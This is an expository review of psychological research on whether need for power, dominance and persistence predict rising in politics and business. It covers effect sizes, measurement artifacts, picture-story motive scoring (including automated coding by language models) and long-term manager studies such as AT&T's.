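# Need for power, dominance and persistence as predictors of political and business success

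## The question, the terms and how to read a correlation

Since the 1930s, psychologists have tried to find out whether people who rise to power in politics and business differ from others in what they want, how hard they push other people and how long they keep trying. The question interests them partly because the most intelligent people do not hold most of the power, and most people with very high test scores never run a ministry or a large company. Luck, family money and opportunity explain some of this. Another proposed reason is sustained motivation, since someone who wants influence and pushes for it for decades will often end up above a cleverer person who never cared to try. Since 2014, researchers with test scores for whole populations have compared drive and intelligence directly.

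Power has several definitions. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), a review of research on organizations, defines it as "having the discretion and means to enforce one's will". *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines it as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. It distinguishes power from status, which is respect that others grant, and from authority, which comes with an institutional role. A minister whom the civil servants ignore has authority but little power. Most studies measure something easier to observe than power in this strict sense, such as a person's post, place in the hierarchy, votes, or influence as judged by colleagues.

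### Seeking a position, attaining it and doing well in it

Studies of "success" often mix three outcomes. The first is seeking a position, by standing for election, applying for promotion or founding a firm. The second is attaining the position or coming to be seen as a leader, which psychologists call leadership emergence. The third is performing well in the position, which they call leadership effectiveness.

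A person's chance of holding a position is their chance of seeking it multiplied by their chance of attaining it if they do. Suppose that 2% of people with some strong motive stand for the town council, against 1% of everyone else, and that both groups win a quarter of their races. The motive then doubles a person's chance of sitting on the council, from 0.25% to 0.5%. A study of candidates alone would correctly find that the motive has no effect on winning, and a study comparing councillors with the public would correctly find that it has a clear effect on holding office.

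Someone can just as easily emerge as a leader without being an effective one. Macmillan's *Leadership, Power, and Group Hierarchy*, a textbook chapter, describes the links between personality and effective leadership as small, even for extraversion, openness to experience and conscientiousness, the traits with the best record. These are three of the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure. The other two are agreeableness and neuroticism.

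Wanting power, acting dominantly and persisting are different things. A person may want power badly but be too shy to dominate a meeting, and someone who dominates every meeting may lose interest in the job within months. Need for power is a lasting disposition to find satisfaction in having an impact on other people, and researchers usually score it from stories that a person writes. Dominance as a trait is assertive and forceful conduct toward others, though some researchers use the same word for a strategy of gaining rank by intimidation. Persistence is continued effort toward a goal. Questionnaires measure it indirectly, through conscientiousness, the trait of being organized, dutiful, hard-working and self-controlled, or through grit, which combines perseverance with interests that stay the same over years.

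Persistence can also improve the odds of success regardless of skill, because people who keep trying get more chances. If each attempt at a position has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Real attempts are not independent, since a defeat can teach a candidate something or scare off donors, but repeated attempts could still make a large difference.

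These distinctions affect empirical results. *Who shall lead?*, a study of informal social organizations, measured standing in several ways and found that each measure was related to a different set of motives or traits. Hope for Power, a form of the power motive, predicted who held executive office. Extraversion and conscientiousness predicted how much influence other members attributed to a person. Dominance, extraversion and emotional stability were associated with how powerful people felt.

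### What a correlation of 0.25 amounts to

Nearly all the findings in this field are reported as correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how far people spread around an average. If someone is one standard deviation above the mean on a trait, the best straight-line prediction is that they will be r standard deviations above the mean on the outcome. The square of r is the share of the variance in the outcome that this prediction accounts for.

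A correlation of 0.25 between a trait and attained power would be typical of applied psychology, where most effects lie between 0.20 and 0.30 according to *Benchmarks*, a guide to effect sizes. Squaring 0.25 gives 0.0625, so the trait would explain about 6% of the variance in attained power. Many readers would conclude from that figure alone that the trait hardly matters.

The following calculation is for a person who scores two standard deviations above the mean on the trait, higher than roughly 98% of people. It assumes that both variables are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and that they jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

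- Expected power: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
- Spread around that expectation: √(1 − 0.25²) = √0.9375 ≈ 0.968.
- Threshold for the top 1% in power: 2.326.
- Distance from the expectation to the threshold: (2.326 − 0.5) / 0.968 ≈ 1.886 standard deviations.
- Share of a normal distribution beyond 1.886: about 0.03.

So such a person has about a 3% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with 1% for people in general. For someone two standard deviations below the mean, the same calculation gives about 0.2%. The high scorer's relative advantage grows further up. If the bell curve holds that far out, which nobody can really check, the high scorer is between five and six times as likely as people in general to be the one person in a million.

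The same numbers are also a reason for caution about using the trait to explain why some people are powerful. The high scorer still fails to reach the top 1% in 97 cases out of 100. Those who do reach it average only about two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean on the trait, and more than nine in ten of them score below the two-standard-deviation mark, because so few people score above it. The same would be true of intelligence if its correlation with power were 0.25. We should therefore expect the very cleverest people to be absent from most high offices, and their absence cannot by itself show that motivation sets the powerful apart.

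Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that squaring r misleads readers about the size of an effect. They suggest comparing r with familiar benchmarks or working out its concrete consequences. They add that even a reliably estimated r of 0.05, which is very small for any single event, may have consequences as events add up. A career in politics or business is a long run of such events, but whether a small advantage builds up over it has to be tested, because each round of promotion also removes weaker rivals, and the survivors may all have the trait. *Effect Size Magnification* notes that small effects should not be surprising, since many factors compete and interact to shape any human outcome.

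### Measurement error

Researchers never observe a motive or a person's power directly. They have a questionnaire, a few stories or some ratings, each with noise in it, and random noise pulls a correlation toward zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise:

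r (corrected) = r (observed) / √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the outcome measure)

Two studies give realistic values for reliability. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, used four items to measure conscientiousness in a large American survey. The items' internal consistency (how well they agree with one another) was between 0.48 and 0.63. Wood and Harms (2017), in *Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power*, had members of student fraternities and sororities rate one another's influence. Agreement between two raters was only 0.34, but a typical member had 33 raters, and the average of their ratings had a reliability of about 0.95.

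If a researcher measures the trait with a reliability of 0.48, asks one colleague about each person's influence (reliability 0.34), and finds r = 0.10, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.10 / √(0.48 × 0.34), or about 0.25.

Correcting for unreliability can overstate a correlation. A short scale may have low internal consistency because its items cover different sides of a trait, and Li and colleagues attribute theirs to a negatively worded item. When they gave their personality scales to a separate sample twice, a week apart, the two sets of scores correlated between 0.81 and 0.90. Using 0.81 in the formula instead of the internal consistency of 0.48 lowers the corrected correlation from 0.25 to 0.19. Corrected and uncorrected figures are therefore not directly comparable, and a corrected figure depends on the choice of reliability estimate, which readers seldom see.

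### Range restriction and survivorship

A correlation also shrinks when a sample contains only people who have already passed a selection on the trait. This is range restriction. Let u be the standard deviation of the trait in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. Then, for selection on the trait alone:

r (in the sample) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If a study includes only people above average on the trait, u is about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.25 in the population drops to 0.15 in the sample. Stricter selection lowers it further. The Macmillan chapter cites a possible example. In 1987, the psychologist Dean Simonton analyzed 100 attributes of past US presidents, dozens of them personality variables, and found no correlation between personality traits and historians' assessments of the presidents' effectiveness. This could mean that personality does not matter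 for governing well. It could also mean that nobody becomes president without unusual ambition and stamina, so the men in the sample differed too little on those traits for a correlation to appear.

Survivorship can also produce the opposite error, an effect where none exists. Suppose 900 of 1,000 founders are stubborn and 100 are not, and 1% of each group builds a large company. Nine of the ten who succeed will be stubborn, so a writer who interviews only those ten could conclude that stubbornness causes success. Counting the founders who failed as well would show that both groups succeeded at the same rate.

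Follow-up studies also lose people, seldom at random. Wood and Harms began with 364 students. A year later, 297 still belonged to their organizations and 181 answered again. Most of those who left had graduated, but among the younger students, those who had described themselves as less cooperative and kind within the group were slightly more likely to leave.

### Reverse causation: power changes the people who hold it

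If managers are more assertive than their staff, assertiveness may have led to their becoming managers, or the job may have made them more assertive. Keltner and colleagues' approach-inhibition theory could explain the second possibility. They proposed that power brings rewards and freedom, which activate a tendency to approach. This tendency includes attention to rewards, quick automatic thinking, good mood and disinhibited behavior. They also proposed that lack of power brings threat, punishment and constraint, which activate inhibition.

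*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin* in October 2025, is a meta-analysis of the theory, meaning that it statistically pools earlier studies. It covers 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples in 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants, and tests eight predictions. Power should go with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, more positive emotion and more disinhibited behavior, and with less attention to threats, less controlled thinking, less negative emotion and less inhibited behavior. The data supported the theory well, and power's links with approach were larger than those with inhibition. Power affected behavior indirectly, through attention, thinking and emotion, and emotion accounted for most of that indirect effect.

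These outcomes closely resemble the boldness, confidence and eye for opportunity that people credit with bringing leaders to the top. A personality test of sitting executives will therefore measure some mixture of the traits that got them there and the ways holding power has changed them. Pooling many studies does not by itself separate the two. The wider literature includes laboratory experiments, where researchers create a feeling of power that lasts perhaps an hour, and surveys of people who have held power for years. The experiments can establish the direction of cause, but only over a short time.

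Feeling powerful and having power also differ in their effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 261 effects from 154 papers. They found that having power made people feel powerful, which increased approach behavior and reduced inhibited behavior. Apart from that feeling, having power increased inhibited behavior. Feeling powerful explained more of people's behavior than having power did.

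In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey, the lead author of the *Psychological Bulletin* study, compares power to caffeine, saying it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has, helpful or aggressive. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 48 papers with 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of a temporary sense of power on helpful behavior. This could be because power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish, as Sabey's view would suggest, or because it doesn't affect helpfulness. If Sabey is right, a trait that gave people a small advantage in gaining power will look like a large advantage among those who already have it.

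A prospective study avoids this problem by measuring people before the outcome and following them until it occurs. Wood and Harms did this with their student organizations. At any one time, the most influential members were the assertive, energetic and talkative ones. Over the following year, however, the members who gained influence were those who had scored higher on cooperative and kind traits at the start (correlations of at least 0.19, whether the members or their peers did the rating). Assertive and energetic traits predicted gains only in the peers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.18 that fell to 0.03 when Wood and Harms controlled for cooperative traits. Being organized and thorough was correlated with influence at any one time but showed little sign of predicting gains.

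The study is small, and the two groups of traits were so strongly correlated (around 0.8) that they are hard to separate. The evidence that influence made people more assertive is also weak. The assertive members may have won their standing earlier, when the groups were new. Wood and Harms also doubt that the result applies to workplaces, where superiors decide promotions and don't have to live with the consequences of a subordinate's bad character.

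Li and colleagues used national panels to compare people who moved from employee to supervisor with people who stayed employees, matching them on age, sex, education, income and starting personality. In the United States, with about ten years between surveys, 90 new supervisors grew more conscientious than 161 matched employees, by 0.37 standard deviations. In Australia, with four years between surveys, the difference between 431 new supervisors and 818 matched employees was 0.12 standard deviations. Heavier job demands appeared to account for the Australian change. Part of the well-known link between conscientiousness and leadership may therefore arise because the job makes people more conscientious.

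*Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) found the opposite in German data. It compared 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not, and found that conscientiousness fell after people started the leadership position. The design of the American and Australian comparison may explain some of the conflict. Li and colleagues counted only people who were still supervisors at the third survey. This excluded anyone who had become a supervisor and then lost or given up the post, and those people may have been less conscientious.

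The German study's findings on the years before promotion give more support to the idea that personality matters. Years before taking the position, future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks than other people. As the position drew nearer, they became still more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, especially the men. A test taken shortly before promotion may therefore already reflect preparation for the role, so the earlier the measurement, the safer it is to read the trait as a cause.

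## From 1938: measuring the need for power through stories

The first tools for measuring the wish for power came from clinical psychology. In 1935 Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray published the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a psychologist shows someone ambiguous pictures and interprets the stories the person tells about them. In 1938 Murray published a list of about twenty needs that he thought all people share, including the needs to achieve, to be close to others and to control them.

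By 1953 David McClelland, John Atkinson and their colleagues had turned the test into a research method, which psychologists now call the picture story exercise. They assumed that people cannot observe many of their own motives, so a questionnaire would miss those motives. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) describes how researchers decided what to look for in the stories. They either aroused a motive in one group and not in another, or compared groups that they expected, on theoretical grounds, to differ in it. They then used the themes that distinguished the two sets of stories as scoring categories.

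Joseph Veroff's scoring system for power (1957) treated the motive as a concern with controlling the means of influence. High scorers behaved assertively in some studies but not in others, and researchers came to suspect that the system measured a fear of weakness, and that high scorers wanted control mainly so that nobody could control them. James Uleman's measure of a need for influence (1972) put more weight on the attraction of influencing people. David Winter drew on both in *The Power Motive* (1973) and widened the definition to a concern with having an impact on other people or the world at large. The change matters for research on careers because someone who only fears other people's power may have little reason to seek a high position.

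In Winter's 1973 system, a coder first decides whether a story contains any power imagery. If it does, the coder adds a point for each subcategory present, such as a stated wish for power, an action toward it, an obstacle or an effect on another character. Winter's later manual (1994) dropped the subcategories, so coders only count images. This saved time and made it practical to score interviews and political speeches too.

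### Collecting and scoring the stories

In *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, Stoeckart, Strick and colleagues (2018) showed 53 students a standard set of six pictures. The pictures showed a ship's captain with a passenger, two women in a laboratory, two boxers, two trapeze artists, a couple by a river and a couple in a nightclub. The students saw each picture for ten seconds, then wrote an imaginative story about who the people were, what they wanted and what would happen next. They had two to four minutes per story, though Schultheiss and Pang recommend about five. The picture disappears before the writing starts so that people don't just describe it.

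A good picture leaves room for different stories. Schultheiss and Pang point out that nearly everyone who sees one boxer punching another will write about a fight, so the picture cannot separate people with a strong power motive from the rest. A boxer staring into space works better because one person may write about a knockout and another about the boxer's evening with his girlfriend. With only one picture, fewer than 40% of people produce any motive imagery, and it takes about five pictures for the scores to begin to resemble a bell curve. With more than eight, the later stories become less valid, probably because people get tired.

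Coders using Winter's later manual mark power imagery wherever a character acts forcefully on others, tries to control, persuade or impress them, or gives help nobody asked for. They also count concern with fame or reputation, and strong emotional reactions to another person's deliberate actions, as power imagery. They mark affiliation (concern with friendly relationships) and achievement (concern with a standard of excellence) as well. The table applies these rules to a short invented story about the ship's captain.

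| Sentence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The captain is on deck reading the weather report. | None | Routine activity |
| A journalist has come aboard and is pressing him to admit that the ship sailed too early. | Power | Attempt to persuade and prove a point |
| It is cold and the wind is getting up. | None | Description |
| The captain orders him off the deck. | Power | Attempt to control someone |
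| He does not shout, because the two of them are old friends and he wants it to stay that way. | Affiliation | Wish to maintain a friendship |
| The journalist goes white with anger and leaves. | Power | Strong emotional reaction to the order |
| Later the captain eats supper alone and writes up the log. | None | Routine activity |
| He does not care what the papers print about him, but the shipping line must keep its good name. | Power | Concern with reputation |

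The story scores four for power, one for affiliation and zero for achievement. Real stories contain much less power imagery. Students in Stoeckart and colleagues' study averaged 5.5 power images across all six stories.

Wordy people produce more images of every kind, so researchers correct for length. In that study, the number of power images correlated 0.55 with the number of words, which averaged 562. The figures imply about one extra image for every 97 extra words. Suppose two students each produce eight power images, one in 700 words and the other in 400. The expected numbers for those lengths are 6.9 and 3.8, so the first student is 1.1 images above expectation and the second is 4.2 above, which gives the second a much higher corrected score. Dividing the images by the words is simpler and gives 11.4 and 20 images per thousand words, but the resulting scores can still correlate with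 length.

New coders practice for at least 12 hours, until their agreement with an expert's scores reaches at least 85%. Agreement is twice the number of images that both people marked, divided by the sum of their two counts. If a trainee marks 10 images, the expert marks 12 and they agree on 9, agreement is 18/22, or 82%, so the trainee must keep practicing.

Trained coders agree fairly well, but less well on power than on the other motives. Stoeckart and colleagues had a second coder score all the stories in their two studies. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two coders' scores match, was 0.69 and 0.84 for power, and at least 0.85 for affiliation and achievement. In *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace*, Brandstätter, Job and Schulze (2016) got better agreement with an online version of the exercise. Their kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but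 that figure is for power and affiliation together.

### Activity inhibition and the two kinds of power motive

The captain's story contains the word "not" twice, which gives it an activity inhibition count of two. Researchers use this count as a rough measure of self-restraint because they reason that people who often write about what characters refrain from doing tend to restrain themselves. The captain who does not shout fits that reasoning, but saying that he is not on deck would raise the count just as much, so the measure needs support from evidence of how people actually behave.

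McClelland and three colleagues looked for such support in *The Drinking Man* (1972), a book about alcohol and motivation. McClelland and Burnham summarize the findings in *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976). People with a high need for power and little inhibition used power impulsively. They were rude more often, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected status symbols such as fancy cars. People with a high need for power and high inhibition controlled their drinking, wanted to serve others and tended to be elected to more offices. The heroes of their stories used power on someone else's behalf.

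McClelland called the first kind personalized power, a desire for influence to aggrandize oneself. He called the second socialized power, a desire to use influence for the good of an institution or other people. The captain in the invented story, who worries more about the shipping line's name than his own, would be an example of socialized power. Both kinds produce a high need for power score, so the score alone cannot show how someone would use a position.

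### The 1976 claim about good managers

McClelland and Burnham argued that good managers in large organizations want power more than they want to achieve or to be liked. People with a strong need for achievement like to do things themselves and get quick feedback, but a manager has to work through others and wait for results. People who most want to be liked make exceptions for individuals, which other staff resent as unfair. McClelland and Burnham's ideal, the "institutional manager", has a high need for power, a lower need for affiliation, and high inhibition. Later researchers tested this profile as the leadership motive pattern.

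McClelland and Burnham's main data came from more than 50 managers in one large American company. Over 70% of the managers had a higher need for power than the average person. The researchers judged how good the managers were by the morale of their subordinates. In the sales division, 80% of the better managers had a stronger need for power than need to be liked, compared with 10% of the poorer ones. In research, product development and operations, the figures were 73% and 22%. To check that morale mattered, they compared the company's 16 sales districts. Districts with higher morale in April 1973 tended to have larger sales gains over the year.

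These differences are large, but they support only part of the claim because they concern power and the need to be liked. McClelland and Burnham wrote that this comparison mattered more for morale than the one between power and achievement. They supported the idea that a high need for achievement makes a poor manager mostly with the argument about delegation and with cases such as "Ken Briggs", a successful salesman who demoralized his staff after his promotion. They gave percentages without the number of managers in each group, and with 16 sales districts the groups may have been very small. Burnham also ran a consulting firm, and he and McClelland recommended selecting and training managers based on the findings.

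The study is also about effectiveness, since everyone in it was already a manager. Only the 70% figure is evidence about who becomes a manager, and the job could have strengthened the managers' interest in power. Brandstätter and colleagues found no sign of a link between need for power and having power at work. Among 97 full-time employees, the motive correlated −0.08 with how much their jobs involved responsibility for others' work and arguing for a point of view. The margin of error is about 0.2 either way, and the participants came from websites about burnout, where power-motivated people in unsuitable jobs might be overrepresented.

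Stoeckart and colleagues review less flattering research, which found that power-motivated leaders respond more to compliments from subordinates and tend to suppress the flow of information in group discussions. Either habit could harm an organization even if morale were good.

### How stable the scores are

If need for power is a lasting disposition, people should get similar scores when they repeat the exercise. Schultheiss and Pang pooled published and unpublished retest studies and fitted this curve:

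r (retest) = 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(days between the tests)

The correlation between repeated tests is 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month, 0.37 after a year and 0.25 after ten years, with no difference between the motives. Li and colleagues' personality scales were much more stable over a week. Schultheiss and Pang nevertheless consider the stability satisfactory and say that it declines at about the same rate as for questionnaires. Some of the decline may be real change, since major life events can alter people's motives.

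If the story measure has a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.25 between need for power and attained power would appear as 0.19, even if researchers measured attained power perfectly. The problem is worse in long prospective studies, because scores for the same motive taken ten years apart correlate only 0.25. A strong correlation between the original scores and promotions over that period would therefore be surprising.

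Scores from different pictures also agree poorly, with internal consistency usually between 0.20 and 0.50. Critics took this as evidence of a bad test. Atkinson replied that a motive weakens for a while once a person has expressed it, much as hunger does after a meal, so a story full of power may well be followed by one with none. In 1982 the psychologist David Reuman found that motive scores which varied a lot from story to story predicted behavior better than consistent ones, as Atkinson's theory implies. The theory can explain why a person's scores differ from picture to picture, but not why their total scores diverge over the years.

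### Implicit and explicit motives

The most serious challenge to the measure comes from research, cited by Stoeckart and colleagues, that found essentially no correlation between story scores for power and questionnaire scores for the same motive. People who often write about domination are hardly more likely than others to report wanting power. Psychologists argued for years about which measure was wrong.

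In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger proposed that stories and questionnaires could both be valid because they measure different motives. In their dual-motive theory, stories measure implicit motives, which people cannot reliably report, and questionnaires measure explicit motives, which are part of how people see themselves. Implicit motives are based on the pleasure people get from certain experiences, and they guide spontaneous behavior. Explicit motives guide deliberate choices and what people say about themselves.

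Several experiments that Schultheiss and Pang review fit this division. In one, the implicit power motive predicted people's gestures, facial expressions and fluency when they tried to persuade someone, but not the content of their arguments. In others, telling people to pursue a power-related goal engaged their power motive only after they had also imagined pursuing it. In a study by Monica Biernat, the implicit achievement motive predicted performance on a mathematics task, but not whether people chose to lead a group.

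The last result makes it harder to explain careers with story scores, because deliberate choices such as standing for election or applying for promotion depend, according to the theory, on explicit motives. An implicit need for power would have to raise people's chance of success once they try, mainly through things they do without planning, such as taking over a conversation or cultivating allies.

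The theory is also hard to refute, because researchers can dispute which behaviors count as spontaneous. Stoeckart and colleagues had students choose leaders for their own group and a rival group from dominant-looking and submissive-looking faces. The choice looks deliberate, but they argued that implicit motives could still influence it because people would go by their immediate feelings about the faces. They may be right, but a theory that allows such exceptions needs to specify them before the results are known.

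### Scoring by computer

An experienced coder needs two to five minutes per story, so a study of 80 people who each write six stories takes 16 to 40 hours. This has kept samples small. Programs from the 1960s onward searched for telltale words and largely failed, because power imagery depends on what characters do to one another rather than on single words. Pang and Ring (2020), in *Automated coding of implicit motives*, tested three neural networks on stories that were not in the training data and considered the results promising. Later researchers used language models that process a whole sentence at once.

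Such models need many examples. *Database of Expert-Coded German PSE Stories*, by Schönbrodt, Hagemeyer and colleagues, provides 183,415 sentences by 4,570 people. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 85,028 sentences. On stories by people outside the training data, the models' codings for power had an intraclass correlation of 0.87 with those of human coders. Nilsson and colleagues also gave three new coders the sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, and the new coders sided with the models in 85% of cases.

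The claim that the models match human coders rests partly on earlier studies, in which single coders agreed on power at an average of only 0.75, according to Nilsson and colleagues' supplement. Those coders scored other stories, so the comparison is loose. The models are also less accurate on individual sentences, where their power scores correlated with human scores at 0.67, but many of the errors cancel out when a researcher adds up a person's sentences.

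In *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, Brede and colleagues (2025) report that their multilingual model achieves accuracy comparable to expert coders. Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) report correlations near or above 0.85 with the hand-coded scores of Winter's training sentences. Their training data contained more than 350,000 sentences (Ring, 2026, *Motivational Computing*).

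Ring then ran all three models on the 1,358 training sentences, 189 of which contain power imagery, and published the results in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026). The model he had worked on found 143 of the 189 and wrongly marked 21 others, which is 81% agreement by the formula used for human trainees. Nilsson and colleagues' model reached 70% and Brede and colleagues' 66%. None of the three met the 85% standard for coding power imagery, although human trainees may practice on the same sentences until they pass.

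In one sentence from Winter's manual, the narrator recalls a friend who pushed them through the ice while skating, a memory that makes people laugh. Experts score the sentence for both power and affiliation. When Ring tested three models on it, his team's model detected both motives, Brede and colleagues' model detected only power, and Nilsson and colleagues' model detected neither. Ring reports that even his team's model has trouble with idioms, metaphors and implied meanings, and he advises researchers to keep checking machine scores by hand, especially for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

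## From 1982: the need for power and managers' careers

McClelland and Burnham scored the stories of managers who already had their jobs. To find out whether the need for power helps people rise, researchers have to score junior managers' stories and then wait years to see who gets promoted. McClelland avoided the wait by using old tests from AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. In 1956 Douglas Bray, a psychologist at the company, had started the Management Progress Study, which followed several hundred young men from early in their management careers. The men took tests, did group exercises and wrote stories about pictures. Bray's team hid the results from the men's bosses, so a good result could not itself bring a promotion.

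### The AT&T result

McClelland and Richard Boyatzis published their analysis of more than 200 of these men in 1982. They scored the old stories for the leadership motive pattern, which required at least a moderate need for power, a low need for affiliation and high inhibition. They then compared the scores with the level of management each man had reached 8 and 16 years after the tests. Managers with the pattern had reached significantly higher levels than the others at both points, according to Steinmann, Ötting and Maier (2016), in *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors and Managerial Success*.

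The men wrote their stories in the 1950s, so a promotion in 1970 cannot have changed what they wrote. The two follow-ups are less independent than they look, because a man who was ahead after 8 years would usually still be ahead after 16. It is also odd that the scores predicted anything over so long a period, since Schultheiss and Pang's retest curve implies that scores taken 16 years apart correlate only about 0.22. If the AT&T result is right, much of the motive's effect may have come early, by helping men win their first promotions, which then put them in line for later ones.

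The pattern predicted promotion only for nontechnical managers. In technical posts and the lower ranks of management, the need for achievement helped instead. The usual explanation is that promotion in these jobs depends on a person's own professional contributions. An engineer, for example, can rise for some time by solving hard problems himself. This fits McClelland and Burnham's argument about achievers but narrows the claim considerably. At most, the AT&T data show that the pattern helps in jobs that consist mostly of influencing people, in a large hierarchy that promotes its senior managers from within.

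### What the cut-offs hide

McClelland and Boyatzis used cut-offs on the scores, so each man either had the pattern or did not. A man with a very high need for power whose inhibition fell just short of the cut-off counted the same as a man with no interest in power. Using cut-offs throws away information and makes it hard to tell which parts of the pattern matter.

Suppose that each of the three cut-offs splits the managers in half and that the three scores are unrelated, so one manager in eight has the pattern. Suppose also that only affiliation affects careers, and that 60% of managers with a low need for affiliation reach middle management, against 40% of those with a high need. Everyone with the pattern has a low need for affiliation, so 60% of them reach middle management. Among the other managers, three in seven have a low need for affiliation and four in seven have a high need, so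 49% reach middle management. The pattern would appear to predict success, by 60% to 49%, even though power and inhibition had no effect.

In 1991 Winter reanalyzed the AT&T data, this time also scoring the men's stories for responsibility, meaning themes such as obligation, moral standards and concern about the consequences of one's actions. Among the nontechnical managers, a high need for power together with high responsibility predicted advancement. This doesn't count as a second confirmation, because the careers were the same. But it suggests another interpretation of the 1982 result, that the successful managers wanted power and had scruples about using it, and that their coolness toward other people was irrelevant to their success.

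In 1994 Ruth Jacobs and McClelland reported another long-term study of promotion. It also followed more than 200 managers, but this time some were women. Kostanić's master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Kad je više manje?* ("When is more less?", 2025), cites the study as evidence that the pattern predicts success for both sexes, though reviewers have described the result for women differently. McClelland was an author of both long-term studies, so neither is an independent test of his theory.

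### Tests in other companies

Cornelius and Lane (1984), in *The power motive and managerial success in a professionally oriented service industry organization*, tested the pattern in a company that taught second languages to full-time students at 23 centers. They studied 21 center managers and 18 curriculum directors, using company records of administrative performance, a survey of subordinates' attitudes, and a measure of how important each manager's center was.

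Managers with the pattern tended to work at the more important centers. The pattern was unrelated to their administrative performance or to their subordinates' morale, the measure McClelland and Burnham had used to identify good managers. Among the first-line supervisors, the need for affiliation was associated with better job performance and more favorable attitudes among subordinates, but the need for power and the pattern were not.

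If a post at an important center is a sign of career success, these results agree with AT&T's about who gets promoted but disagree with the 1976 study about who manages well. However, with only 21 people in the sample, a correlation has to exceed 0.43 to be statistically significant, so Cornelius and Lane could easily have missed a real effect on performance. They thought that wanting to influence others might not matter much for managing professionals, which is similar to the explanation for AT&T's engineers.

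Steinmann, Dörr, Schultheiss and Maier studied the pattern again in 2015 with 70 German managers. Need for power alone correlated −0.11 with how far the managers' teams met their goals and 0.06 with the recent change in the managers' income. Each figure has a margin of error of a little over 0.2 either way, so the results are compatible with a modest benefit for income but only a very small one for team goals.

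The 2015 study treated each motive as a continuous scale and tested whether the motives changed one another's effects. Managers did best when power, affiliation and inhibition were all high. This supports the 1982 pattern for power and inhibition but reverses it for affiliation, since the AT&T managers were expected to do better with a low need for affiliation.

Changes in work may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. Steinmann and colleagues argue that companies now have flatter hierarchies and more teams, so managers need to coach people and build networks. But they also cite studies from the 1960s in which a need for affiliation distinguished the more effective managers in jobs that consisted of getting others to cooperate. Cornelius and Lane's study of supervisors also dates from before these changes, in the early 1980s. These earlier findings suggest that the kind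 of job may matter more than when the study was done.

Another possibility is that the affiliation score mixes two motives. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish a longing for approval and fear of rejection from an interest in people's welfare and development. A manager who fears rejection will avoid telling an employee that his work is poor, but one who cares about the employee's development may say so to help him improve. Whether affiliation looks harmful or useful would then depend on which kind of manager is more common in the sample.

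### What 70 leaders can show about three motives

The 2016 study by Steinmann and colleagues tested need for power in combination with achievement instead of inhibition. Seventy leaders wrote stories online about the standard six pictures, and one follower of each leader filled in a questionnaire. The leaders had spent an average of 13 years in leading positions, and more than a third were general managers or board members. Need for power alone had no significant correlation (−0.18 to 0.11) with any of the eight outcomes, which included the followers' satisfaction and performance and the leader's income growth. Inhibition had only one significant correlation: followers of more inhibited leaders were less satisfied with their jobs (−0.32), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

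The main result was a three-way interaction. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one motive depends on the level of another. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself changes with the level of a third. For income growth, the regression coefficients give this effect of power on a leader whose need for achievement is one standard deviation above the mean:

effect of power = −0.07 − 0.04 + (0.13 + 0.15) × affiliation = −0.11 + 0.28 × affiliation

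Here and in the table, "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the mean. Each extra standard deviation of power goes with 0.17 points more income growth on a five-point scale if affiliation is high, and 0.39 points less if it is low. The table uses the same method to compare four kinds of leader with a leader who is average on everything. All four have a high need for achievement and average inhibition, and the differences shown are predictions.

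| Need for power | Need for affiliation | Follower's job satisfaction (7-point scale) | Leader's income growth (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.43 | +0.06 |
| Low | High | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| High | Low | −0.55 | −0.18 |
| Low | Low | +0.03 | +0.60 |

Leaders high in all three motives have the most satisfied followers, but predicted income growth is highest for leaders who want to achieve and care little about power or people. Steinmann and colleagues also note this, and cite a ten-year study in which the need for achievement predicted earnings while a socialized power motive predicted accomplishments at work. Income growth is a rough measure of career success, because leaders answered a single question about the previous 12 months, whereas AT&T's records covered 16 years of promotions.

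A significant interaction in such a study is a reason to doubt that power has the same effect on every leader, but it is poor evidence about the best combination of motives, because hardly anyone has the combinations in question. The three motives were almost uncorrelated in this sample, and about 16% of people score at least one standard deviation above the mean on each motive, so only 0.4% should do so on all three, or 0.3 of a person among 70 leaders. The top row of the table is therefore mostly extrapolated from leaders with less extreme scores.

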